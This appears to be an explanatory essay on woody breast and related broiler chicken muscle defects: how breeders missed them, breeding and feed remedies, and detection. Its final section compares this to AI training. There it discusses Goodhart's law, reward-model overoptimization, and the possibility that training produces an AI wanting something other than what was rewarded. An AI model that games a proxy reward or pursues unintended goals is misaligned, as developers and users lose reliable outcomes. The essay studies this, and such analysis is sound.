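The birds in the last row, which Aviagen raised as commercial broilers, weighed at least 40% more than its heaviest pedigree birds. The company's routine slaughter tests would have missed the last two or three weeks of growth in birds raised to that size.

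Breeders have a good reason to test birds young. Neeteson and colleagues explain that early measurement keeps the time between generations short, which speeds up genetic progress. Waiting until eight or nine weeks would reveal more about heavy birds but could slow improvement in every other trait. A company can partly avoid this by slaughtering siblings of the breeding candidates late while breeding from the candidates as usual, but the results might arrive after it has chosen the parents.

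Aviagen already knew that its test conditions could be misleading. It keeps pedigree birds on unusually clean farms, so since 2000 it has also raised some of their siblings in less hygienic housing to find families that do well in both. But its published comparison of the two environments uses body weight at 35 days, so it accounts for dirtier farms but not for birds grown to heavier weights.

The difference in weight is well documented for the 2010s, but Aviagen's figures come from after the defects had appeared. In earlier years, researchers were also studying light birds from breeding companies' lines. This suggests that the companies slaughtered their own test birds at similar weights, but the researchers' papers do not confirm it.

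Weight can't be the whole explanation, because anyone who scored light birds for white striping would easily have found it. About half of the fillets from Aviagen's high-yield Scottish line had stripes, and those birds weighed 2.5 kg on average.

Woody breast can be common in light commercial birds too. The Ontario flocks weighed about the same as Aviagen's Scottish birds, but most of the Ontario fillets were at least mildly woody, compared with about 3% in the high-yield pedigree line. Differences in scoring must explain some of this gap, and crossbreeding may explain some as well. If crossbreeding does contribute, the pedigree birds were misleading partly because they were purebred.

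A few researchers examined heavy purebred birds. Sandercock and colleagues slaughtered 48 broilers at eight weeks, when they averaged 3.7 kg, and cut samples from their fillets. If one in ten birds in those lines had severe woody breast, there would be less than a 1% chance of finding none among 48. The paper does not mention hard fillets, so severe woody breast may still have been rare in those lines. But the researchers were not scoring hardness, and they froze the samples before testing their tenderness. They may have found a few hard fillets and not thought them worth reporting.

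### Who had a reason to look?

The companies and farmers that produce chicken earn their money in different ways, and they see the bird at different stages.

| Business | What it mainly sells or gets paid for | When it could notice woody breast |
|---|---|---|
| Primary breeder | Breeding stock | When it scores its own birds or customers complain |
| Farmer | Raising live chickens | When someone feels the birds' breasts |
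| Processor | Whole birds and cuts of meat | When workers debone the fillets |
| Shop or restaurant | Packaged or cooked chicken | When staff or customers handle the meat |

A farmer whose pay depends on live weight loses no money when a fillet is hard. Breeders rely on complaints to learn about problems, and their customers are more likely to notice slow growth or poor feed conversion than slight damage inside a muscle. Processors have the strongest reason to look for the damage, but they don't choose which pedigree birds to breed from.

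Processors have not always had much reason to look for these defects either. Petracci and Cavani point out that processors became responsible for texture, appearance and water loss once companies sold parts and deboned meat. When most chickens were sold whole, a hard or striped muscle would usually have reached a kitchen before anyone saw it. Aviagen says there is still no practical way to count the defects in markets that sell whole carcasses.

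This helps explain why nobody was looking for fillet defects in the 1970s, but not why they were missed later. By 2005, American companies sold few broilers whole, and plant workers handled enormous numbers of fillets. If severe woody breast had been common then, plants would have had the opportunity and a financial reason to notice it.

Demand for larger birds probably mattered more. Bailey and colleagues cite industry figures showing that the average live weight of American broilers rose by 30 g a year for 30 years, or about 0.9 kg in total. Heavier birds give processors more meat per carcass, but they also reach the weights at which woody breast is common. A strain that had seemed healthy at 2 kg could therefore become a problem at 3 kg or more without any genetic change.

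Competition between breeders is less likely to correct a defect that every strain has, because customers have no unaffected strain to switch to. Aviagen reports that the defects occur in all modern broilers, including slower-growing ones. A processor comparing two strains might have seen a clear difference in yield but only a small difference in a defect it was not yet counting.

These incentives are mostly inferred from who owns the bird at each stage. No published case seems to show a company finding hard fillets and ignoring them because someone else would pay. In the United States, one company often owns the birds, supplies the feed and runs the slaughter plant, so it would bear the cost of its own choice of strain and slaughter weight.

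Breeders selected against deep pectoral myopathy, leg defects and heart failure even though farmers and processors also bore most of the direct costs of those problems. Neeteson and colleagues say their breeding programme receives continuous feedback from the rest of the supply chain. Divided incentives probably delayed feedback on woody breast, but they did not stop breeders from responding once the problem was visible.

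### How steady selection can produce a sudden outbreak

Even if liability to woody breast rose gradually, the number of affected birds could have risen abruptly. The following calculation illustrates this, but is not an estimate of what happened.

If each bird's liability is normally distributed and 1% of birds exceed the threshold for severe woody breast, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If selection then raises average liability by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new average, and about 9% of birds exceed it. The table extends the calculation in both directions.

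| Average liability, in standard deviations from the starting point | Birds beyond the threshold |
|---|---|
| -2 | 1 in 130,000 |
| -1 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 0 | 1% |
| +1 | 9% |
| +2 | 37% |
| +3 | 75% |

Every step is the same size, but the first, from -2 to -1, adds about 4 affected birds per 10,000, which no processor would notice. The step from +1 to +2 adds about 2,800. Someone counting only hard fillets would see almost none for a long time and then what looked like an outbreak of a new disease, even though breeders had not changed how they selected birds.

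The timing is plausible. If a breeder selected only for yield, white striping would increase by about 1.3 standard deviations per decade, based on estimates from Aviagen's Tennessee line. If liability to woody breast rose at that rate, the share of affected birds would go from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 11 in about 15 years.

Raising the age at slaughter can have a similar effect much faster. Maynard and colleagues tabulated results from the trial of male birds slaughtered at 38 and 47 days. The rise in woody breast over those nine days equals a shift in liability of about 1.9 standard deviations counting every case, or 1.2 counting only scores above 1.

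A breeder who found a defect in 1% of such birds slaughtered at 38 days could therefore expect it in roughly 13% to 32% at 47 days. The gap between test birds and commercial birds would matter most in the early years, when tests still found few cases.

No one counted the defects before 2009, so nobody can check how closely the real increase followed this curve. A change in feed or farming could also have caused a sudden rise. Woody breast varies in severity, so there is no single threshold, and people may have started reporting mild cases only after severe ones prompted them to look. The calculation shows only that an outbreak can appear sudden without a sudden cause.

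### What the breeding delay adds

Changes in breeding take about four years to reach farms, which made the problem harder to correct. When Aviagen made reducing the defects part of its breeding goal in 2012, farmers could not expect to benefit before about 2016.

In the illustration, four more years at the Tennessee rate would raise average liability by about half a standard deviation. If 9% of commercial birds were affected when the breeder first noticed the problem, about 20% would be affected before its correction reached them. The increase would seem to speed up as the breeder began to correct the problem.

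However, the delay does not explain why breeders missed the defects. Pedigree birds are about four years ahead of the birds on farms, so they should have given breeders an early warning. But staff could detect the defects only if they scored the affected muscle in birds old and heavy enough to have them.

### What an early measure could have shown

A breeder would have needed to measure something that changes in healthy-looking birds to detect rising susceptibility before many fillets turned hard. Aviagen was already doing this for other diseases. It used an X-ray device to find leg bone disorders that staff could not yet see, and blood oxygen readings to identify birds at risk of heart failure.

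The obvious candidate for a marker of muscle damage was creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged fibres into the blood. Sandercock and colleagues found that its level was four to five times as high in broilers as in layers and traditional breeds. Levels also differed consistently between lines of the same general type, so a breeder could have used them to compare lines. The broiler and laying lines came from breeding companies, including Cobb and Aviagen.

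Suppose creatine kinase has a correlation of 0.5 with liability, and the two rise together over time. A breeder tests 100 birds when the defect affects 1 in 2,300, and another 100 when it affects 1 in 100. The average enzyme level should rise by half a standard deviation, which is about 3.5 times the standard error of the comparison, so the breeder would almost certainly detect the change. But the chance that none of the 200 birds had the defect would be more than one in three. This too is only an illustration, since nobody knows what the correlation was.

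Creatine kinase could have misled breeders because it comes from muscles all over the body, and rough handling or heat can raise it. In the comparison by MacRae and colleagues, the line with the lowest breast yield had the most creatine kinase, so a company that relied on this result might have concluded that larger breasts were healthier. Counting dying fibres in the breast would have been slower but would have measured damage to that muscle specifically.

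Even with a good measure, breeders could not have predicted when the outbreak would come, because nobody knew how much hidden damage a muscle could have before it hardened. To predict it, a company could have kept a few hundred siblings of its pedigree birds until they were eight or nine weeks old and then handled their fresh fillets. This would have required some feed and space but no new technology, and it would have shown how the strain performed at the weights customers were starting to demand.

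## Can the defects be reduced without giving up yield?

Woody breast can probably be reduced without giving up yield. Breeders seem able to reduce it by about a tenth each year while breast yield keeps rising, and a well-timed cut in one nutrient has roughly halved severe cases in some flocks with little loss of meat. But no known treatment eliminates the disease, and there is less evidence on white striping. Much of the research comes from Aviagen, which sells the birds.

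### Selecting against the defects

Neeteson and colleagues note that Aviagen's staff check live breeding candidates for woody breast by touch, but have to rely on slaughtered siblings to assess white striping and spaghetti meat. The siblings' fillets also help staff select against woody breast, because a bird with a soft breast may still carry genes that raise the risk. Aviagen's chief technical officer, Alfons Koerhuis, says in Feed & Grain's *Breast meat myopathies decline as new strategies emerge* that the company now also uses 3D imaging to assess the meat of live birds.

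To test whether this selection works, Bailey and colleagues compared ordinary commercial Ross 708 broilers with birds two years ahead of them in selection. They produced the advanced birds by using great-grandparents as parent stock, which skipped some of the usual multiplication steps. Both groups hatched together and grew up in neighbouring pens until they were 55 to 62 days old. The researchers repeated this with four hatches and scored 440 birds from each group. Aviagen's handbook gives the results for each hatch:

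| | Hatch 1 | Hatch 2 | Hatch 3 | Hatch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woody breast, commercial birds | 6.6% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| Woody breast, advanced birds | 5.7% | 7.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Breast yield, commercial birds | 33.0% | 33.1% | 31.5% | 31.4% |
| Breast yield, advanced birds | 33.1% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 32.8% |

On average, woody breast affected about 6.0% of the advanced birds and 7.3% of the commercial birds, a relative reduction of 18.4%. The paper's abstract gives the relative gain in breast yield as 1.02%, but its results section gives 2.4%, which the figures for the four hatches support. The 1.02% may be a ratio misreported as a percentage, since the advanced birds' yield was 1.02 times that of the commercial birds.

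The trial is weaker evidence than its headline result suggests. If the percentages are shares of birds, about 32 of the 440 commercial birds had woody breast, compared with 26 of the 440 advanced birds. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. Bailey and colleagues report a probability below one in a thousand, but they seem to have calculated it from the four hatch ratios while treating the commercial result as exactly 1 each time, which leaves out the chance variation among the commercial birds. The difference was in the same direction in all four hatches, which does strengthen the evidence.

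The advanced birds also all came from a single parent flock, while the commercial birds came from ordinary field flocks kept elsewhere. Bailey and colleagues matched the ages of the parent flocks where they could, but in the fourth hatch the advanced birds' parents were 54 weeks old and the commercial birds' were 39. That hatch also showed the largest differences between the two groups. Without it, the advanced birds had 16% less woody breast and 1.7% more breast yield. All three authors worked for Aviagen, and nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the trial.

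It's also unclear how far the result applies to mild cases. In one trial that Maynard and colleagues list, about 42% of Ross 708 males had some woody breast at 56 days, around six times the rate in Aviagen's commercial birds. Aviagen's group included females in three of the four hatches, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in how people scored the fillets.

Balanced breeding can raise yield and reduce woody breast together even if the two traits conflict, though more slowly. Even with the genetic correlation of 0.41 from the Tennessee line, about 18% of birds would have better than average breeding values for both traits. The trial therefore doesn't rule out the theory that higher yield increases woody breast, although Aviagen's handbook treats it as evidence against that theory. A breeder who stopped selecting for yield could presumably reduce woody breast faster, but the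 trial doesn't show how much faster.

If the improvement is real and continues at the same pace, woody breast would halve about every seven years. The decline could be faster. Che and Hall (2024), in *Spaghetti meat and woody breast myopathies in broiler chickens*, argue that the high heritability found in commercial crossbreds leaves more room for selection than the low figures from purebred lines suggest. Aviagen doubts that selection alone will ever eliminate the defects.

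### Slowing growth for part of the bird's life

Genetic improvements take about four years to reach farms, so the review *Myopathies in broilers* (Barbut, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) presents breeding as the long-term remedy and nutrition as a short-term one. Bailey, one of the review's authors, is from Aviagen.

The simplest nutritional treatment is to give birds less feed. In a joint project of Aviagen and Auburn University, Meloche and colleagues gave Ross 708 males 95% of what unrestricted birds ate. At 43 days, the average woody breast score was 0.54 in the restricted birds and 1.59 in the unrestricted birds, on a scale from 0 to 2. At 50 days, the scores were 0.39 and 0.70, and the restricted birds weighed 3.58 kg instead of 3.75 kg. The exact size of the effect is doubtful because the unrestricted birds' score more than halved between 43 and 50 days, although woody breast usually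 gets worse with age.

A 4.5% difference in weight seems too small to explain the whole improvement, so the speed of growth probably matters as well as the final size. But slower growth raises production costs. In a separate Aviagen trial, birds given 95% of normal feed took 46.4 days to reach 3.35 kg, compared with 43.6 days for unrestricted birds, and needed 7% more feed per kilogram gained. Most farms also lack the equipment to ration feed this precisely.

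Diluting the feed is easier, but it didn't work. When Meloche and colleagues reduced its energy and nutrients by up to 10%, the birds ate more and reached about the same weight. In one experiment, diluting the feed only from day 8 to day 14 raised the rate of severe woody breast at 35 days from 18% to about 33%. The handbook's figures for a second dilution experiment are probably a copying error, because the seven percentages are almost exactly the same as those it lists for a lysine experiment, and its description of the results fits the lysine experiment.

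Lysine is an amino acid that chickens need to build muscle. Feathers contain little of it, so a shortage affects plumage less than a shortage of some other amino acids would. Chickens also don't seem to notice a lysine shortage, so they don't eat more to make up for it. Feed mills usually add lysine separately, so they can add less.

The table shows four experiments from the handbook. The weight of breast meat is calculated from body weight and breast yield.

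| Lysine, as a share of the recommended level | Age at slaughter | Severe woody breast, normal feed | Severe woody breast, less lysine | Breast meat per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, days 15 to 25 | 41 days | 58.6% | 19.7% | 763 g fell to 675 g |
| 75%, days 15 to 25 | 43 days | 50.0% | 21.7% | not given |
| 85%, days 12 to 26 | 61 days | 39.3% | 18.8% | 1,300 g fell to 1,248 g |
| 85%, days 15 to 32 (commercial males) | 58 days | 11.6% | 6.4% | 1,285 g, then 1,283 g |

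The larger cut prevented more disease but greatly reduced the amount of meat. With the smaller cut, birds grew more slowly for a while and then had time to catch up before slaughter. In the commercial trial, which Aviagen ran with one of its customers, severe cases in males fell by almost half and the amount of breast meat hardly changed. Females had almost no severe woody breast on either diet (0.4%).

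Aviagen says the smaller cut had no significant effect on performance in the 61-day experiment, but the treated birds had 4% less breast meat on average. The difference could be chance, or a real loss that the experiment was too small to confirm. If the loss was real, the treatment would pay for itself only if severely woody meat sold for at least 19% less than normal meat. For the birds slaughtered at 41 days, the break-even discount would be about 28%, before counting the extra feed they needed per kilogram.

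The timing of low-lysine feed matters because satellite cells multiply most in young chicks. Aviagen advises farmers not to start it before day 14 and to limit it to a quarter of the bird's lifetime feed. A Ross 308 slaughtered at 42 days eats about 4.7 kg in total, including 0.5 kg by day 14. A quarter of the total is 1.2 kg, so a bird that started the low-lysine feed on day 14 would return to normal feed by day 25 or 26.

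Other researchers' results are less consistent. Hoque and colleagues cite one trial in which woody breast did not differ between two levels of lysine, but the levels were fairly similar (0.99 and 1.07), so the trial may have missed an effect. In another trial they cite, cutting lysine to 63% or 70% of the usual amount reduced both the defects and growth.

Reducing all amino acids seems to work similarly. In *Effects of Reduced Amino Acids and Apparent Metabolizable Energy on Meat Processing*, a 30% cut reduced slight and moderate woody breast in two strains, but the birds also weighed less. Cutting feed energy by 16% instead increased moderate woody breast in Ross 708 birds at 47 days. Hoque and colleagues describe a more promising experiment, in which a 15% cut in amino acids during the middle of the growing period reduced woody breast without harming growth.

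### Treatments that don't slow growth

A feed additive that protected the muscle without slowing growth would avoid this trade-off. One candidate is guanidinoacetic acid, which birds convert into creatine, a quick energy reserve for muscles. Meat by-products contain creatine but plants do not, so birds on all-plant diets have to make their own. Bailey cites trials in which the additive reduced the defects in birds on such diets and also increased breast yield. Hoque and colleagues list further positive results at doses of 0.06% and 0.12% of the feed. Neither review gives the size of the reductions, so the additive is hard to compare with a lysine cut.

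Phytase, an enzyme that helps chickens digest phosphorus from plants, has a mixed record. Feed companies usually add 500 to 750 units per kilogram. Aviagen tested up to 3,000 units in two trials:

| Trial | Age | Average woody breast score, no phytase | Average score, 3,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly maize and soya | 49 days | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| United Kingdom, mostly wheat and soya | 46 days | 0.63 | 0.28 |

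Only the British difference was statistically significant. In the American trial, birds on the highest dose weighed about 3% more than those without phytase, so the extra growth didn't come with more disease. Greene and colleagues had also found less woody breast with phytase, by about 5% according to Hoque and colleagues. *Novel 4th-generation phytase improves broiler growth performance and reduces woody breast severity* reports both benefits for a newer version of the enzyme. In another Aviagen trial, giving phytase and cutting lysine worked no better than cutting lysine alone.

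Antioxidants, which should help if oxidative stress contributes to the damage, have had mixed results. Several trials of vitamin E, at doses from 15 to 400 units per kilogram, found no significant effect, but one that combined it with omega-3 fats reduced woody breast. Selenium failed in one experiment, but a mineral mixture containing it worked in another. Hoque and colleagues also list successes with yeast, with chromium in heat-stressed birds, and with a fibre called chitosan for white striping, but a failure with probiotics.

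Researchers are testing so many additives, and scoring so few birds per pen, that some additives will seem to work by chance. A single positive result is therefore weak evidence, especially if the company that sells the additive took part. AB Vista, for example, makes the phytase that Greene and colleagues tested. A larger trial could compare guanidinoacetic acid, phytase and reduced lysine in the same flock, with fillets scored by people who don't know which feed each bird had.

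A diet that keeps sick birds growing might even increase woody breast. In *Effects of Dietary Corn Type and Coccidiosis Challenge on Broiler Meat Quality*, Cáceres, Sobreira and colleagues (2026) infected some birds with coccidiosis, a parasitic gut disease. They fed the birds either ordinary yellow corn or orange corn, which gave the feed about twice as many carotenoids (pigments that can act as antioxidants). Infected birds on orange corn kept their breast weight but had the most woody breast of any group, while those on yellow corn lost breast weight and had the least severe woody breast. Only eight birds per group were scored, and Cáceres and colleagues describe the result as an association, not a causal trade-off.

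Better incubation and housing might also reduce the defects without slowing growth, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Egg temperature affects how many satellite cells a chick develops, and stale air can damage a young bird's heart and blood vessels. Bailey infers that better conditions should reduce the defects, and Aviagen recommends keeping carbon dioxide below 3,000 parts per million. Aviagen also advises farmers to avoid sudden growth spurts, which can happen after they remove part of a flock and the remaining birds have more room at the feeders. None of this advice is backed by a measured reduction in woody breast, but much of it is still worth following because good ventilation helps birds in other ways.

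Aviagen also wants chicks to quadruple their weight in the first week, and says that commercial records link poor early growth to more woody breast and spaghetti meat. It says in its handbook that restricting feed in the first 11 days increased both woody breast and white striping, but the handbook's figures don't clearly show this. The average woody breast score rose only from 0.23 to 0.27, and the white striping score fell from 0.74 to 0.61.

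A change that helps with one defect can make another worse. Che and Hall report that vaccination against coccidiosis is linked to less woody breast but more spaghetti meat. Spaghetti meat also depends partly on what happens after death, and is more common in plants that chill carcasses in water than in plants that chill them in air. Processors may therefore be able to reduce spaghetti meat without changing the birds, though this is much less likely for woody breast.

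### Lighter birds and slower-growing breeds

Companies can also avoid much woody breast by slaughtering birds earlier. Maynard and colleagues tabulate two separate trials of Cobb males, one in which 16% had some woody breast at 33 days and another in which 43% had some at 46 days. Casey Owens told Feed & Grain that some plants processing birds of 3.6 kg or more have rates as high as 20%, while others have rates below 10%. According to Massimiliano Petracci of the University of Bologna, European producers already reduce slaughter weights where they can.

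The birds on normal feed in Meloche and colleagues' lysine experiments give a rough idea of the costs:

| | Slaughter at 48 days | Slaughter at 61 days |
|---|---|---|
| Live weight | 3.59 kg | 4.55 kg |
| Breast meat per bird | 0.98 kg | 1.30 kg |
| Feed per kg of breast meat | 5.9 kg | 6.8 kg |
| Birds per tonne of breast meat | 1,019 | 769 |
| Severe woody breast | 36.6% | 39.3% |

The younger birds needed about 14% less feed for the same amount of breast meat, but a company would have to buy, raise and slaughter about a third more of them. Severe woody breast was almost as common at 48 days as at 61, so slaughtering earlier may do little to reduce it unless the birds are well under seven weeks old. These were separate experiments, so the comparison is approximate.

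Slower-growing breeds are a more expensive option. Large food companies in the United States and Europe have pledged to buy them, and woody breast is one of the reasons people give. A 2021 report cited by Petracci, based on a University of Guelph comparison of breeds, found more of these defects in faster-growing birds. But Składanowska-Baryza and colleagues found that slower-growing breeds can still have large breasts and a lot of woody breast.

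Their birds needed 56 days to reach a weight that Aviagen's Tennessee line reached in 40. They had about 680 g of breast meat each, compared with about 880 g for the Tennessee line. A farmer would need 29% more of the slower birds to get the same amount of breast meat, and each would live 40% longer. If barns stand empty for two weeks between flocks, each bird place would produce about 40% less breast meat a year. The slower birds would also use more feed to stay alive for the extra 16 days. Breast meat would have to cost more, unless shoppers were willing to pay more for the rest of the bird.

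The effect on welfare depends on how much better each bird's life is. Producing the same amount of breast meat from slower-growing birds would require about 80% more total days of chicken life. Those extra days are a benefit if the birds have good lives, but the change could increase total suffering if their lives are only slightly less bad. The welfare case for these breeds rests on leg and heart health as well as woody breast.

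Breeders could instead offer a bird that still grows quickly but has a smaller breast. Aviagen's moderate-yield line in Scotland had a woody breast rate of 0.16% at 40 days. Such a bird would yield less breast meat, so it is less attractive to companies that mainly sell fillets, but it might suit those that sell whole birds.

### Finding and using affected fillets

Sorting protects customers from hard fillets and recovers some of the meat's value, but by then the birds have already had the disease. Most plants still rely on people to look at the fillets and squeeze them. This is slow, and two people may disagree, particularly if the meat is at different temperatures. Measuring how strongly a fillet resists pressing is more objective and agrees well with scoring by hand.

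According to Hoque and colleagues, near-infrared spectroscopy is one of the most promising methods for a fast production line. A sensor shines infrared light on the fillet and measures the reflected light, which depends on the meat's protein and how the meat holds water. The result can vary with the layer of muscle tested. Adding a camera could help, because a computer can combine the fillet's shape and colour with the infrared reading.

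Machine-learning systems learn to classify fillets from examples scored by people. If those scores are inconsistent, the system will learn the scorers' errors and may seem more or less accurate than it is. Training it on measured hardness would partly solve this problem.

Even an accurate sensor can reject many good fillets when severe cases are uncommon. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 fillets are severely woody, and a sensor correctly classifies 90% of the woody fillets and 90% of the normal ones. It will catch 90 woody fillets and miss 10, but also reject 90 good ones. Half the rejected fillets would be fine, so a plant might want a person to check them before grinding them.

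Processors can slice a moderately woody fillet instead of grinding all of it, Parker Hall of the chicken company Perdue Farms explains in WATTAgNet's *Perdue processed woody breast meat can appeal to consumers*. They can sell the side nearest the bone, which is usually softer, and use the harder side nearest the skin in sausages or nuggets. Perdue tested nuggets made with 25%, 50% or 75% woody meat and found no significant difference in taste or in which ones people chose, but found small differences in texture. Mixtures with more woody meat produced fewer nuggets.

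Better uses for woody meat reduce the financial loss, and with it the pressure on breeders to prevent the disease. Sensors could increase that pressure if plants shared the results. If a machine scored every fillet the same way, breeders could see which strains and farms had the most woody breast. Those scores would also replace the small samples that researchers now depend on. aviNews describes a University of Arkansas project, also led by Owens, that used movement sensors and machine learning to try to predict woody breast in live broilers. If that works, farmers could find affected flocks before slaughter.

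### Has woody breast become rarer?

People in the industry say the defects have declined. Koerhuis says that Aviagen's own trials and feedback from its customers show a significant fall over several years. Hall of Perdue says in the California Poultry Federation's *Woody breast syndrome is declining but still in need of answers* that breeders promise a 10% reduction each year, and "that's about what we see." Hall's statement is better evidence than a breeder's because Perdue processes chickens and has to deal with the hard fillets. The 10% figure also matches the rate in Aviagen's trial.

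But neither company seems to have published yearly counts, and no independent survey has measured the trend. The article that quotes Hall also misreports the Ontario survey, describing 70.5% of fillets as severely woody when those were the milder cases and 11.8% were severe. Che and Hall (2024) put the rate of severe woody breast at 7.3% to 12%, but the studies they cite for that range date from 2022 or earlier.

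Heavier birds may be cancelling out some of the genetic progress. The average American broiler weighed 2.97 kg in 2023, according to *Skeletal muscle metabolic characteristics and fresh meat quality defects*. Preliminary figures in USDA's *Weekly Poultry Slaughtered Under Federal Inspection* (2025) put the average at 3.08 kg in one week of September 2025, up from 3.04 kg in the same week of 2024. These increases are small, but they show that American producers as a whole have not adopted lighter slaughter weights as a remedy.

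Che and Hall left white striping out of their comparison because nearly all commercial fillets now have some. In February 2026, the American Meat Science Association's *Poultry Myopathies*, a webinar whose speakers included Owens and Bailey, described woody breast and spaghetti meat as a continuing challenge for the industry.

Repeating the Ontario survey would be a good check on the industry's account. If severe woody breast has fallen by 10% a year since 2019 and 2020, it should now affect about 6% of fillets from birds of the same weight at the same plants, down from 12%. The researchers would need to use the original scoring scale, and ideally also measure hardness with a machine so that later surveys wouldn't depend on one person's sense of touch.

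## What does a failure that appears late in optimisation suggest for AI?

Breeders selected broilers for breast yield for decades, which helped farmers produce more meat from less feed. Then a new problem, woody breast, became common, especially in birds heavier than the ones breeders usually tested. AI developers also train their systems to score well on measured targets, and a target that has worked well for years might similarly start to do harm when they push it further.

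Breast yield is a proxy, a measured quantity that people optimise in place of what they want, which here is the value of the meat. A breeder has over-optimised yield only if raising it further lowers that value, and it's unclear whether this has happened. In the trial of five commercial strains, woody breast was nearly twice as common in the highest-yielding strain as in the lowest-yielding one. But the highest-yielding strain's breast meat would be worth less per kilogram of live bird only if woody fillets sold for at least 34% less than normal ones.

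So for the companies, woody breast may be a cost of pursuing a target that is still profitable. The birds are only harmed, since they gain nothing from a higher yield. The comparison with AI also assumes that selection for yield caused much of the disease, which is probable but not proven.

### Who has compared breeding with AI training?

Few people have compared selective breeding with AI training, and nobody seems to have used woody breast as the example. Writers on AI more often use natural selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, point out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans use condoms. Training could likewise produce an AI system that wants something other than what its developers rewarded.

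*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, an AI researcher's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, calls animal breeding a better comparison for AI training because people can deliberately shape training. The researcher expects that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably behave that way across the whole range of present human behaviour. If careful breeders ran the process, it might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

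*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, an online essay, makes a similar case using dogs. People bred dogs to get along with humans, and many breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked. It concedes that a superintelligent dog might still not want the future that humans want.

Broilers provide only weak evidence against this optimism. They improved on the traits that breeders selected for, including leg health, and failed on one that nobody was scoring. Breeding for friendliness could therefore produce friendly animals with problems in other traits. Pugs, for example, have trouble breathing because breeders wanted flat faces. The comparison is more reassuring if AI developers' tests cover everything that matters.

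*The Darwinian Honeymoon* uses chickens to argue about humanity's future rather than about training. It suggests that domestication was good for chickens at first, because farmers had no practical alternative to letting them range freely. Vaccines, antibiotics and better breeding later let farmers produce more chicken while treating the birds worse. Humans might similarly be enjoying a period when economic growth happens to need them.

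Misztal and Lourenco (2024), in *Interpretive Summary*, describe how selecting livestock for production reduced their fertility, and how breeders halted the decline by adding traits such as fertility to their goals. Breeders have since moved to genomic selection, which uses DNA to predict breeding values, and there are unofficial reports of new problems in several secondary traits. If those reports are right, a programme that has corrected one side effect can still produce others when selection becomes more powerful.

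### Goodhart's law and its four types

This kind of problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too vague to be much help in diagnosing a failure, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four types. The chicken examples in this table are not from the paper, and the last two are hypothetical.

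| Type | What goes wrong | Example with chickens |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly luck | The best-scoring parents have chicks with lower yields than their own |
| Extremal | The link between score and goal changes outside the familiar range | Larger breasts go with better meat in light birds but more disease in heavy ones |
| Causal | Someone changes the score without changing the goal | A plant injects water into fillets to make them heavier |
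| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | A supplier breeds birds that do well only in a customer's tests |

Breeders deal with the regressional type every day. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality X and unrelated error Z, both normally distributed. A candidate that scores s above average will then have an expected true quality above average of:

s × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

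If X is a bird's breeding value for yield and Z is everything else that affects its yield, the fraction is the heritability. The gain is smaller than the scores suggest but never becomes a loss, so luck of this kind can't explain woody breast.

The extremal type fits best. Larger breasts were associated with better meat in Hubbard's light birds, and yield had a clear genetic link with woody breast only in the heavier of Aviagen's two high-yield lines. Someone could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about heavy birds from accurate measurements of light ones.

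Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways a failure can appear late in optimisation. In one, a single relationship holds everywhere, but people have approximated it too simply from a narrow range. In the other, the relationship itself changes at some boundary, as the link between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. A muscle whose fibres outgrow their blood supply would fit the second description, but the damage could also increase along a smooth curve. The difference matters because better measurements in light birds might reveal a curve, but would reveal little about a boundary that no bird had reached.

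Goodhart's law fits this case imperfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant define the effect as a collapse in the relationship between proxy and goal, but a bird with a higher yield still has more breast meat. The main problem was that yield didn't measure something else breeders cared about. Yield may also have become a less accurate measure of healthy muscle, if swelling made diseased fillets heavier.

Whether further optimisation stops helping or does harm depends partly on how errors in the score are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a score that is the sum of the goal and an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the problem is mild. If very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal, the highest scores can go with worse outcomes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) divides the possible results into three forms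 of the law: benign, where further optimisation is useful; weak, where it is useless; and strong, where it is harmful.

Suppose the true quality of answers is normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A scorer rates 999 answers in 1,000 correctly but gives the other one 10 points too many. If we pick the highest-scoring of 10 answers, its true quality averages about 1.5. With 100 answers, that rises to 2.3. With 1,000, it falls to 1.4, because the highest-scoring answer is now usually one that the scorer overrated.

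### A learned reward that rises and then falls

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI system that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones as a proxy for human judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimises such a score too hard. They used GPT-3 series models, which are far weaker than today's.

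Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes so that it produces higher-scoring answers. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, even though the proxy score kept rising. The curves that fit best were:

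best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the gold score. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. The constant α reflects the initial gain in the gold score, and β reflects how quickly the proxy fails.

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the peak would be at d = 2. Since d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, this means choosing from about 150 answers. The gain would not reach zero until about 24 million answers, so some gain would remain even well past the peak.

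Gao and colleagues give an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | -0.19 | -0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
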